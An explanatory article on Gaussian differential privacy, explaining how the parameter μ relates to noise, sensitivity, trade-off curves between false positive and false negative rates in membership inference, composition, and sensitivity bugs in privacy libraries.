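# Gaussian differential privacy: what the parameter μ says about noise, privacy budget and membership inference risk

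## What does differential privacy promise about one person's record?

Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) measures how much a published statistic, or a model trained on personal data, can reveal about any one person in the data. It is a form of differential privacy, a field that dates from 2006 and whose methods Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have adopted. The standard guarantee uses two numbers, ε and δ. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019; published in a statistics journal in 2022) introduced GDP, which uses a single number, μ. When μ is close to zero, someone who sees the release can hardly tell whether a given person's record was used, but when μ is large, they may be able to tell with near certainty.

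### A count with noise added

Suppose a clinic publishes the number of its patients who have a certain diagnosis, and the number is 101. Most readers would learn nothing about any individual from this, but a reader who already knows the status of every patient except one, and counts 100 diagnoses among them, can work out that the last patient has the diagnosis. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) discusses a similar case from the census, where one woman's record moves a published count from 522 to 523. What that count reveals about her depends on what the reader already knows and how the reader reasons, and experts disagree on what to assume about either.

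Differential privacy avoids this disagreement by making the answer random. The clinic draws a number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, adds it to 101 and publishes the sum, which might be 102.7. We can then compare two distributions of possible answers, one with the patient's record in the data and one without it, instead of asking what 102.7 reveals. If the two distributions are nearly the same, no analysis of the published answer can reveal much about that record.

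A *mechanism* is any randomised algorithm that takes in a dataset and releases an output, such as a noisy count or a trained neural network. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ in one person's record. Under some definitions, one dataset lacks that record, and under others it has a different record in its place, so both datasets are the same size. The Census Bureau had to use replacement for the 2020 census because it had already published the exact total of 331,449,281 people, which deleting a record would have contradicted. Either change moves the clinic's count by at most 1, but replacement moves some other statistics further than deletion does.

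That largest possible movement is the *sensitivity* of the statistic, written Δ. For a release of several numbers, Δ is the largest Euclidean distance between the exact results on two neighbouring datasets. Sensitivity depends on how the statistic is defined, not on the particular data in the file. A count of patients has sensitivity 1 in a clinic of any size. A total of appointments could have sensitivity 50 if one patient might have made 50 visits, and the clinic would have to cap each patient's contribution to lower it.

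The founding paper, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017; first published at a conference in 2006), centered on sensitivity. It showed that the noise needs to be only large enough to cover what one person can change, which for several applications was much less than earlier analyses had called for. The paper used noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal. The *Gaussian mechanism* uses normal noise instead, and the clinic's release is about the simplest example, with Δ = 1 and a noise standard deviation σ = 2. The published count is within about 4 of the true count 95% of the time, an error that is noticeable for 101 patients but trivial for 10,000.

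### The definition with ε and δ

A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, or (ε, δ)-DP, if for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every event E,

P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

An event is any set of outputs, such as "the published count is above 103". The datasets are fixed, so the only randomness is the mechanism's noise. The condition must also hold with S and S′ exchanged, so a record can't make an output much more or much less likely. When δ = 0, which is called pure differential privacy, ε alone limits the ratio of the two probabilities. An ε of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, and an ε of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7.

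Normal noise cannot satisfy the pure version. Suppose the clinic's true count is 101 with the patient's record and 100 without it. The published count exceeds 103 with probability 15.9% in the first case and 6.7% in the second, a ratio of 2.4. It exceeds 110 at most a few times in a million in either case, but the ratio there is about 12 and keeps growing at higher counts, so no finite ε bounds the ratio for every event. The δ term allows for the excess probability. For ε = 1, the event that needs the largest δ is a count above 104.5, which has probability 4.01% with the record and 1.22% without. Multiplying 1.22% by e gives 3.32%, so δ must cover the remaining 0.68% or so. With δ rounded up, the clinic's count satisfies (1, 0.0069)-DP. It also satisfies (2, 0.00001)-DP and infinitely many other pairs along a curve.

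Kifer and colleagues warn against reading δ as the probability that the protection of ε fails, a common mistake. In the clinic example, with the record present, the published count lands in the region where the likelihood ratio exceeds e about 4% of the time, roughly six times the value of δ. A mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies (0, δ)-DP, which is why the usual advice is to keep δ far below one over the number of records. The Gaussian mechanism has no such catastrophic outcome, since any count it could publish with the record it could also publish without it.

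The definition also deliberately leaves out one kind of harm. Dwork and colleagues imagine an adversary who knows that Alice smokes and then reads a differentially private study linking smoking with lung disease. The adversary concludes, perhaps correctly, that Alice is at high risk, but would have concluded the same if she had stayed out of the study. Differential privacy limits the difference that her own record makes.

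### Guessing membership as a statistical test

In a *membership inference attack*, the attacker uses that difference to guess from the output whether a given record was in the data. In the clinic example, the published number comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, centred on 100 if the record is absent and on 101 if it is present. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test compares the likelihoods of the output under these two hypotheses. With normal noise, this means guessing "present" when the published count is above a cut-off. With the cut-off at 103, the four possible outcomes have these probabilities.

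| | Attacker guesses "absent" (count of 103 or less) | Attacker guesses "present" (count above 103) |
|---|---|---|
| Record absent, true count 100 | Correct: 93.3% | False positive: 6.7% |
| Record present, true count 101 | False negative: 84.1% | True positive: 15.9% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attack labels as members, here 6.7%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that it identifies, here 15.9%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of members that it misses, so TPR and FNR add up to 100%. Statisticians call the FPR the significance level or type I error, the FNR the type II error, and the TPR the power of the test. A guess that ignored the output would have equal FPR and TPR.

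The attacker can move the cut-off to 100.5, halfway between the two true counts. The TPR then rises to 59.9%, but the FPR rises to 40.1%. A cut-off that catches more members also produces more false accusations, and with this much noise no cut-off gives both a high TPR and a low FPR. Statisticians normally want a test with few errors, but here the clinic wants the attacker's test to be wrong as often as possible. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) starts from this reversal.

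In these terms the definition becomes quite concrete. Take E to be the set of outputs at which the attacker says "present". Then, as Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, write it, (ε, δ)-DP requires that every possible test obey

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,

together with the same inequality with TPR and FPR exchanged. For the clinic at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0069, an attacker who accepts an FPR of 6.7% can have a TPR of at most 18.8%. The cut-off at 103 reaches 15.9%, which is the best that any test can do at that FPR, so this one pair already overstates the risk a little.

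### Why the attacker knows so much

The attacker in the test above had to know everyone else's diagnosis to narrow the true count to 100 or 101. Kulynych and Honkela call such an attacker a *strong adversary*, someone who knows the mechanism, the target record and every other record in the dataset, but not whether the target was included. In the clinic's case, this attacker can subtract 100 from the published number to get 0 or 1 plus noise.

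Few real attackers know every other record. Differential privacy assumes one who does because a limit on that attacker also holds for everyone who knows less, so the clinic does not have to guess what outsiders know today or what may leak next year. The same limit applies to an attacker who knows only a probability distribution over the other records. Kifer and colleagues proved that, for the usual versions of differential privacy, the worst-case TPR at each FPR does not change when the other records come from an arbitrary distribution instead of a fixed list, even if those records depend on one another.

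The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the mechanism, so a clinic that adds normal noise can publish σ, and researchers can correct their estimates for the noise. Outside researchers could not do this with the 2010 census, because the Census Bureau protected records by swapping some of them between households and had to keep the swap rate secret.

The assumption makes the limits pessimistic because they are calculated for an attacker with nearly perfect information. An attacker with ordinary information may do far worse.

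### From error rates to a new parameter

The 2006 definition of differential privacy compared probabilities. In *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (2008; journal version 2010), Wasserman and Zhou explained it to statisticians in terms of hypothesis tests. They proved that under pure ε-DP, if someone who fully knows the mechanism tests which of two values a person's record had, the power of the test is at most e^ε times its significance level. At a 5% significance level and ε = 0.1, the power cannot exceed 5.5%, so the test is practically worthless. At ε = 1 the limit is 13.6%. At ε = 4 a companion inequality, which is tighter when ε is large, gives a limit of 98.3%. That barely constrains the test, although a mechanism would have to use its whole privacy budget to reveal that one fact for the power to get that high.

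Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2015, turned this consequence into an equivalence. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP if and only if every test on every pair of neighbouring datasets satisfies both

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε · FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

Describing privacy as a pair of error rates therefore loses no information. This description also makes it possible to work out the exact guarantee under *composition*, when several mechanisms run on the same data and their privacy losses accumulate. Adding up the ε's and the δ's was known from the start to give a valid guarantee, but the sum is often too pessimistic. The exact guarantee for k releases is a list of (ε, δ) pairs that all hold at once.

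A list of (ε, δ) pairs is necessary because a single pair can overstate how well some attacks can do. For example, a mechanism that answers the question "does this patient have the diagnosis?" truthfully with probability 73% and falsely otherwise satisfies pure DP with ε = 1. If it answers twice, with fresh randomness each time, the two answers together satisfy both (2, 0)-DP and (0, 0.462)-DP by the formula of Kairouz and colleagues. The two conditions together give the exact limit on attacks. At an FPR of 20%, no attack can have a TPR above 66%, but (2, 0) alone would allow 89%. At an FPR of 1%, the exact limit is 7.4%, but (0, 0.462) alone would allow 47%.

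The gap can be much wider for machine learning, where training a model may involve thousands of noisy steps. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examined an image classifier whose developers added noise at each of 2,000 training steps. A full analysis of the noise shows that the TPR is at most 61% when the FPR is 10%. Someone who knew only the ε at δ = 0.00001 could conclude only that the TPR is below 99.95%.

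Dong, Roth and Su concluded that (ε, δ)-DP is "mis-parameterized" because, in general, no single pair can express the guarantee left after several releases. Even finding the best ε for a chosen δ is computationally hard when the releases differ. Other researchers had already proposed definitions whose parameters add up exactly across releases with Gaussian noise, such as Rényi and concentrated differential privacy, but these measure a distance between distributions and no longer translate directly into an attacker's error rates. Dong, Roth and Su kept the error rates by using a whole curve as the privacy parameter. For each FPR, the curve gives the lowest FNR that any test could reach. Within this very general family of curves, they singled out those that come from telling apart two normal distributions with the same spread and means μ apart.

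## What does it mean for a release to be μ-GDP?

A release is μ-GDP if using it to tell whether a person's record was in the data is at least as hard as telling a draw from N(0,1), the standard normal distribution, from a draw from N(μ,1), the same distribution shifted right by μ. This must be true at every false positive rate, so the definition compares two whole curves, each showing the lowest achievable false negative rate at each false positive rate.

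### The trade-off function

Let P be the distribution of the mechanism's output without the record and Q the distribution with it. An attacker's test assigns to each possible output a probability of guessing "present". Usually that probability is 0 or 1, but the attacker may also toss a coin. Every test has an FPR, written α here, and an FNR. The *trade-off function* of P and Q gives the lowest FNR available at each α:

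T(P,Q)(α) = inf { FNR of a test : the test's FPR is at most α }.

Here, inf (infimum) means the lowest value the tests reach or come arbitrarily close to. A high curve means good privacy, because even the best attacker misses many members.

Dong and colleagues proved that a function f from [0,1] to [0,1] is the trade-off function of some pair of distributions if and only if it is non-increasing, convex, continuous and never above 1 − α. A trade-off function is non-increasing because an attacker allowed more false accusations never has to miss more members. It never exceeds 1 − α because an attacker who ignores the output and guesses "present" with probability α has an FNR of 1 − α, and the best test does at least that well. It is convex because an attacker who chooses at random between two tests can reach any point on the straight line between their error rates, so the curve can't rise above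 that line. These three properties already make the curve continuous everywhere except at α = 0, which needs a separate argument.

Conversely, any function f that meets the four conditions is a trade-off function. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q has the cumulative distribution function f(1 − x), then the trade-off function of P and Q is f.

The conditions do not require the curve to start at 1. If f(0) = 0.99, an attacker can identify 1% of members with no false positives, because some outputs occur only when the record is present.

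Answering a commentator on their paper in *Rejoinder*, Dong, Roth and Su (2021) described the trade-off as a thought experiment about someone trying to determine whether a record is in the data. It can therefore be worked out from the mechanism's definition, without carrying out these tests or simulating attacks.

### The curve for two normal distributions

Now let P be N(0,1) and Q be N(μ,1), with μ > 0. The attacker sees one number x and has to guess which distribution it came from. As in the clinic example, the best test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the density of x under Q divided by its density under P. The attacker guesses "present" when the ratio is above some threshold and tosses a coin when it equals the threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same FPR has a lower FNR.

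For the two normal distributions the ratio is

exp(−(x − μ)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(μx − μ²/2).

The ratio increases with x, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold t on x. The best attacker guesses "present" when x is greater than t. Ties have probability zero, so they don't matter.

The error rates follow from Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) is at most t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.841. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the corresponding t, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 because 90% of draws fall below 1.28.

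If x comes from N(0,1), the attacker makes a false accusation when x exceeds t:

α = 1 − Φ(t).

If x comes from N(μ,1), then x − μ is a standard normal draw, and the attacker misses the member when x is at most t:

FNR = Φ(t − μ).

The first equation gives t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). Putting this into the second gives the Gaussian trade-off function, which Dong and colleagues write as G_μ:

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

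For example, when μ = 0.5 and the FPR is 10%, 1 − α is 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.2816. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.7816, and Φ(0.7816) is 0.7828. An attacker who accepts a 10% FPR will therefore miss at least 78.28% of members and catch at most 21.72%, which is also the figure Gomez and colleagues list for this μ.

The clinic's count has exactly this curve. Subtracting 100 from the published count and dividing by 2 turns the two possible distributions into N(0,1) and N(0.5,1), so the count's μ is 0.5. The threshold of 1.2816 corresponds to a published count of 102.56.

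### The definition

A mechanism usually has many pairs of neighbouring datasets, each with its own trade-off function. Dong and colleagues call a mechanism M *f-differentially private*, or f-DP, if all of those functions lie on or above a chosen trade-off function f:

T(M(S), M(S′))(α) ≥ f(α) for every α and all neighbouring S and S′.

A mechanism is *μ-GDP* if it satisfies this condition with f = G_μ. The inequality sets a lower bound because a higher curve means that attackers make more errors, which may confuse readers used to ε, where smaller is safer.

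Two neighbouring clinic datasets differ in one patient's record. If that patient does not have the diagnosis, the true count is the same for both datasets, so the output distributions are identical and the trade-off function is 1 − α. If the patient does have it, the trade-off function is G₀.₅. Neither function falls below G₀.₅, so the noisy count is 0.5-GDP. It is also 0.6-GDP and 3-GDP, because G₀.₆ and G₃ are lower than G₀.₅, but the smallest valid μ gives the strongest guarantee.

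In this example, the same pair of neighbouring datasets is the worst case at every FPR. For other mechanisms, one pair may be the easiest to tell apart at low FPRs and another at high FPRs. The curve f then has to lie on or below both pairs' trade-off curves, and may not match the curve of any single pair.

The condition also applies with S and S′ exchanged, which swaps the two kinds of error. On a graph, this reflects the curve in the line where FPR and FNR are equal. G_μ is its own reflection, so the guarantee is equally strong whether an attacker tries to prove that someone was in the data or that they were not. Dong and colleagues showed that a mechanism satisfying the guarantee for an asymmetric f also satisfies a symmetric and possibly stronger one, given by the higher of f and its reflection at each α.

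### What the curves look like

The curve plots the FNR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. For μ = 0 the two normal distributions coincide, and the curve is the straight line of blind guessing from the top left corner to the bottom right. As μ grows, the ends stay fixed while the middle moves towards the bottom left corner, where an attacker would make no errors. For each curve, the table gives the FNR when the FPR is 10% and the error rate at the point where the FPR and FNR are equal, which is Φ(−μ/2).

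| μ | Lowest FNR at 10% FPR | Lowest rate at which both errors are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 61.1% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.13% |

At μ = 0.5 the curve bends slightly below the straight line, and at μ = 1 the bend is clearly visible. At μ = 3 the curve runs close to both axes and turns sharply near the corner, and at μ = 6 it is almost indistinguishable from the axes. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 "basically non-private". These labels are their judgment, since the curve changes smoothly as μ increases, without a jump at any of these values.

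Every Gaussian curve with μ above zero also drops vertically from its starting point. The slope at any α is minus the likelihood ratio at the attacker's threshold. As α approaches zero, the threshold moves out and the ratio grows without limit. This unbounded ratio is also why normal noise cannot satisfy pure differential privacy.

### How an (ε, δ) guarantee looks on the same graph

An (ε, δ) pair also corresponds to a trade-off function. If we solve the two inequalities of Kairouz and colleagues for the FNR, we get

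f_{ε,δ}(α) = max { 0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α) }.

A mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP if and only if it is f-DP with this f, so f-DP includes the older definition as a special case. The graph starts at a height of 1 − δ and falls in a straight line with slope −e^ε until it meets the diagonal. It then follows a gentler line with slope −e^(−ε) and reaches zero at an FPR of 1 − δ.

For the pair (1, 0.0069), which the clinic's count satisfies, the line starts at an FNR of 99.3% and the corner is where both error rates are 26.7%. The count's true curve lies above these lines and nearly touches them at an FPR of 1.2%, which corresponds to the cut-off of 104.5 that determined δ, and at the mirror-image point, where the FNR is 1.2%. The gap is wide between these two points. At an FPR of 26.7%, the true curve has an FNR of 54.8%, more than twice the value at the corner.

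According to *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024), a review by one of the inventors of GDP, a mechanism at the corner would have to have a likelihood ratio of either e^ε or e^(−ε) for every output, except for outputs of total probability δ that reveal the answer. Normal noise can produce any positive ratio, and most outputs have a ratio near 1 when μ is small.

Each further (ε, δ) pair that the count satisfies adds two more lines. The tightest pair for each ε gives lines tangent to the smooth curve, and at each α the curve equals the highest of these lines. The infinite list of these pairs is therefore equivalent to G₀.₅, which takes a single number to specify.

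However, a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero does not imply μ-GDP for any finite μ. The pair's trade-off curve starts at 1 − δ, while every Gaussian curve starts at 1, so no Gaussian curve fits underneath it. Gomez and colleagues proved that for every such pair, some mechanism satisfies it but is not μ-GDP for any finite μ.

### Why later computation cannot weaken the guarantee

After publishing 102.7, the clinic might round it to 103, divide it by a public population figure or use it in a forecast. None of these steps can make the patient's record easier to detect, provided that they do not use the original data again. This property is called *post-processing*, and it holds for every f-DP guarantee. An attacker who has the raw output can apply the same processing and then run any test designed for the processed version, so every pair of error rates available after processing was already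 available before it. The same argument covers a model trained with differential privacy, since its predictions on new inputs are computed from the released model.

Post-processing often makes the attacker's task harder. Suppose the clinic announces only whether the noisy count is above 103. An attacker can still achieve the FPR of 6.7% and FNR of 84.1% that this cut-off gives, but can achieve other rates only by sometimes ignoring the announcement. At an FPR of 40%, the lowest possible FNR is now 54.1%, compared with 40.3% for an attacker who sees the noisy count.

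David Blackwell proved a converse in the early 1950s, in work on when one experiment is more informative than another. Let P and Q be one pair of distributions and P′ and Q′ another. If T(P,Q) is at or below T(P′,Q′) at every α, then the same randomised procedure turns P into P′ and Q into Q′, and it can be applied without knowing which of the two distributions the input came from.

For normal noise, the procedure is to add more noise. If the clinic's count has a noise standard deviation of 2, adding fresh normal noise with variance 12 raises the total variance to 16 and the standard deviation to 4, which gives a release with μ = 0.25. Anyone who has the first count can produce the second this way, but nobody can reverse the step. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that a procedure exists even when the outputs are of different kinds, such as a number and a yes-or-no answer, as long as one curve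 is never above the other. Kairouz and colleagues brought the theorem into differential privacy and used it to prove that their composition formula is exact.

### Why the trade-off function is enough

Blackwell's theorem also shows that the error rates used in f-DP leave out nothing that another suitable privacy measure could capture. Su requires such a measure to describe how different the two output distributions are and never to increase under post-processing. Suppose two pairs of distributions have the same trade-off function. By Blackwell's theorem, one procedure turns the first pair into the second, so the second cannot have the larger value. Another procedure turns the second pair into the first, so the two values must be equal. Any measure that meets Su's requirements therefore depends only on the trade-off function.

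The post-processing requirement rules out Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the clinic multiplied its published count by ten, this distance would be ten times as large, although nobody would have learned anything more.

Other measures pass but lose information. Rényi differential privacy, for example, limits the Rényi divergence, which is based on an average of the likelihood ratio raised to a power called the order. A higher order gives more weight to extreme ratios. Dong and colleagues compared the pair N(0,1) and N(ε,1) with a yes-or-no answer that is truthful with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The Rényi divergence is at least as large for the normal pair at every order above 1, which suggests that the normal pair is easier to tell apart.

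The error rates do not support this. With ε = 0.5, the yes-or-no answer is truthful 62.2% of the time, and an attacker who believes it has an FPR and an FNR of 37.8% each, for a sum of 75.5%. For the normal pair, which has the same curve as the clinic's count, no test can bring the sum below 80.3%. At an FPR of 1%, though, the ranking reverses, because the TPR can reach 3.4% against the count but only 1.6% against the yes-or-no answer. The two trade-off functions cross, and no ranking by a single number, or even by the whole set of Rényi divergences, can show that.

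### When one guarantee is stronger than another

A smaller μ gives a higher G_μ at every FPR strictly between 0 and 1, so Gaussian curves never cross. A mechanism described exactly by G₀.₅ is therefore more private than one described exactly by G₁, whatever error rates the attacker prefers. By Blackwell's theorem, anyone could simulate the G₀.₅ mechanism from the output of the G₁ mechanism.

Pairs of ε and δ have no such order. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Identification, Amplification and Measurement*, state exactly when one pair implies another. A guarantee of (ε₀, δ₀) implies (ε, δ) if and only if

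δ ≥ δ₀ + (1 − δ₀) · max(0, e^(ε₀) − e^ε) / (1 + e^(ε₀)).

The clinic's count satisfies both (1, 0.0069) and (2, 0.00001), but neither pair implies the other. Converting the first pair to ε = 2 leaves δ at 0.0069. Converting the second to ε = 1 with the formula gives a δ of about 0.557, eighty times larger than 0.0069. If one clinic published only the first pair and another published only the second, a reader could not tell which had promised its patients more privacy.

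Comparing only the ε's can rank mechanisms incorrectly. Gomez and colleagues point out that a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31). This matters in practice because developers usually choose δ based on the size of the dataset, so the ε's reported for different datasets often have different δ's.

Even two mechanisms with the same ε and δ can give different protection. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two mechanisms of the kind used to train models, which differ in their noise and in the fraction of the data sampled at each step. Both satisfy (4, 0.08)-DP, but their protection differs at other values of ε. When two mechanisms' trade-off functions cross, neither ranks above the other under Blackwell's theorem. Such crossings also occur between Gaussian and Laplace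 noise, and Kaissis and colleagues consider them the norm in practice.

The same limitation applies to μ when the mechanism's own trade-off curve is not Gaussian. The smallest μ for which the yes-or-no answer that is truthful 62.2% of the time is μ-GDP is 0.62, so by μ alone it looks less private than the clinic's count at 0.5. It is less private against an attacker who wants the lowest total error, but it protects better at an FPR of 1%. A μ of 0.62 still bounds every attack against it. Comparing the two values of μ ranks the guarantees, but it ranks the mechanisms only if G_μ is the exact trade-off function of each.

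## How do noise and sensitivity determine μ?

For a statistic released with normal noise, μ is the sensitivity divided by the noise standard deviation:

μ = Δ/σ.

The clinic's count has Δ = 1 and σ = 2, so μ = Δ/σ = 0.5. Doubling the noise halves μ, and doubling the amount by which one patient can change the result doubles μ. To reach a target μ, the clinic sets σ = Δ/μ. If it releases the total number of appointments, capped at 50 per patient, it needs a noise standard deviation of 100 to get the same μ of 0.5.

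### Why the ratio is exact

The proof by Dong and colleagues is short. Let θ(S) be the exact statistic on a dataset S. The published value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, whose mean is θ(S) on one dataset and θ(S′) on its neighbour. The attacker can subtract θ(S) from the published value and divide by σ. This step is reversible, so it doesn't change the achievable error rates, and it turns the two distributions into N(0,1) and N(d/σ,1), where d is the distance between θ(S) and θ(S′). (If θ(S′) is smaller, changing the sign gives the same pair.) The trade-off function of this pair is G with parameter d/σ. Since d is at most Δ, and a smaller shift gives a higher curve, no pair of neighbouring datasets has a curve below the one for Δ/σ. The mechanism is therefore μ-GDP with μ = Δ/σ.

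No smaller μ is valid, because some pair of neighbouring datasets has exact values that are Δ apart, or arbitrarily close to Δ apart, and that pair has the lowest curve at every FPR.

### Releases with many numbers

A table of counts or a trained model contains many numbers, and its sensitivity is a Euclidean distance. Suppose the mechanism adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. The probability density depends only on the length of the noise vector, so rotating the coordinates leaves the distribution unchanged.

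We can therefore rotate the coordinates until the first axis runs along the line between the two exact results, θ(S) and θ(S′). The two means then differ only in the first coordinate. Every other coordinate has the same distribution with or without the record and is independent of the first, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Only the output's position along that line helps the attacker. The noise in that position has standard deviation σ, so the proof for a single number applies. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025), a tutorial on private training, uses the same symmetry to extend the result from single numbers to vectors.

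The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula. With 10,000 coordinates and σ = 2, the noise vector has a length of about 200, while one record might move the exact result by only 1. μ is still 0.5, because nearly all of that noise lies in directions that an attacker can ignore. All of the noise affects an analyst who needs all 10,000 numbers, so the analyst loses more accuracy as the number of coordinates grows, even though the privacy stays the same.

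### The noise multiplier and the factor of two

The *noise multiplier* z is the noise standard deviation divided by the sensitivity, so

μ = 1/z.

The clinic's count has z = 2. Many papers write σ for this ratio, including work by Pillutla and colleagues and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026). In that notation, a release with sensitivity 0.5 and "σ = 1" has a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and a μ of 1. A reader who took σ for the standard deviation would incorrectly calculate μ as 0.5.

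A more common trap comes from model training. In DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, each example has a gradient, a vector that describes how the example would adjust the model. The software shortens any gradient longer than a fixed clipping norm C, adds up the results and adds noise with standard deviation zC. Here z is the noise divided by C, and C may not be the sensitivity. Removing an example takes away a vector of length C at most. Replacing an example can exchange a vector of length C for its opposite, which moves the sum by 2C. The same noise therefore gives

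μ = 1/z if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, and μ = 2/z if they differ by replacing one.

With z = 2, μ is 0.5 for adding or removing an example and 1 for replacing one. At an FPR of 10%, an attacker can reach a TPR of 21.7% when trying to tell whether a particular example was in the data, and 38.9% when trying to tell which of two particular examples was. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, describes a guarantee for replacement as about twice as strong as one with the same ε for adding or removing. It also describes a third relation, in which a special "zero" record replaces the original. The dataset stays the same size, but a clipped sum changes by at most C, as it does with removal.

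The factor is not always two. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) gives the sensitivity of a sum of values between L and U as max(|L|, |U|) for adding or removing a record and U − L for replacing one. The last column of the table shows μ for replacing a record when the noise is just enough to give μ = 0.5 for adding or removing one.

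| Each person's contribution to the sum | Δ, add or remove | Δ, replace | μ for replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, as in the clinic's count | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A number from −1 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A gradient of length at most C | C | 2C | 1 |
| A body temperature from 35 to 42 °C | 42 | 7 | 0.083 |

The temperatures reverse the usual order because every patient contributes at least 35 to the sum. According to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), a guarantee for replacing a record normally also covers adding or removing one, with the same parameters, unless the algorithm forbids null values. The sum of temperatures has no null value because zero is outside the permitted range.

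Software can treat the size of the dataset as public under the replacement relation, but must keep it secret under the add-or-remove relation. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, found that Opacus, a widely used library for private training, assumed the add-or-remove relation but set its expected batch size from the exact number of records. They recommend that libraries store the relation alongside the privacy parameters, because users may not know which one a system assumes.

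### What happens if the sensitivity is too low

If a developer underestimates the sensitivity by a factor of c, the noise is c times too small and the true μ is c times the reported one. Suppose the clinic's software sets the sensitivity of a total to 1, but one patient can add 5. With σ = 2, the software reports μ = 0.5, while the true value is 2.5. At an FPR of 10%, the highest possible TPR is then 89% instead of 22%. Overestimating the sensitivity is safe, but adds more noise than the reported μ requires.

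To save memory, developers sometimes average the gradients of a few examples and clip the average, instead of clipping each gradient. One example can then reverse the direction of the clipped average, so the sensitivity is twice the clipping norm. This halves the effective noise multiplier and so doubles μ. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), which presents a library for testing private algorithms, describes this mistake as frequent.

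In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues found a larger error in the code for a new training method. The loss function averaged over the batch, which divided each example's error signal by the batch size before the code clipped it. After clipping, one example could still contribute up to the full bound, but the code divided that bound by the batch size when setting the noise. With batches of 4,096 images, the noise was 4,096 times smaller than the bound required. The developers had claimed an ε of 0.21 at δ = 0.00001. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models with one extra mislabelled image and 100,000 without it, and showed that ε was at least 2.79. They suggest checking that the gradient of a batch is no longer than the batch size times the claimed sensitivity, which would have caught the bug.

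Casacuberta and colleagues showed that rounding and overflow can make the sensitivity of a computed sum much larger than that of the exact sum, and that nearly all differential privacy libraries had ignored this. A μ calculated from the exact sensitivity can therefore be too low. In one of their examples, a dataset has about a billion values, none larger than 1. Removing one value should change the sum by 1, but rounding errors build up differently in the two sums, so the computed results differ by 33. Noise with σ = 2 would then give a μ of 16.5 instead of 0.5. The datasets in their examples are contrived, but an attacker who can send custom queries to a live system may be able to create similar conditions with real data. In one test against software meant to be private, an attack exploiting this flaw identified the dataset correctly in all but 3 of 20,000 runs.

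Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. One library limited the range of its data and calculated the sensitivity for the limited values, but then computed its statistic from the original data. A single outlier could change that statistic without limit, so no amount of noise would be enough.

### Several releases about the same people

Suppose the clinic publishes one count for each of four conditions and adds fresh noise with σ = 2 to each count. A patient might have all four conditions, so removing one record can lower every count by 1. The four counts form a vector, and this change has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. The sensitivity of the vector is therefore 2, and μ = 2/2 = 1.

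The same method works when the releases have different sensitivities and different amounts of noise. Divide each release by its own noise standard deviation, so that all the noise has standard deviation 1. One record can then shift the first release by at most μ₁ = Δ₁/σ₁, the second by μ₂, and so on. The shift of the whole vector has length √(μ₁² + … + μₙ²) at most. Because the noise is rotationally symmetric, only this length matters, so

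μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ²).

We can check the formula with a count published four times. An attacker who averages the four answers reduces the noise standard deviation from 2 to 1, which raises μ from 0.5 to 1.

Dong and colleagues proved that the formula also gives a valid guarantee for μ-GDP mechanisms that don't use normal noise. By Blackwell's theorem, an attacker could generate each release's output from a single normal draw, taken from N(0,1) without the record or N(μᵢ,1) with it. An attacker who sees only the outputs therefore can't do better than one who sees the draws. The guarantee also holds if an analyst chooses each query after reading the earlier answers, as long as each release satisfies its μᵢ whatever those answers were.

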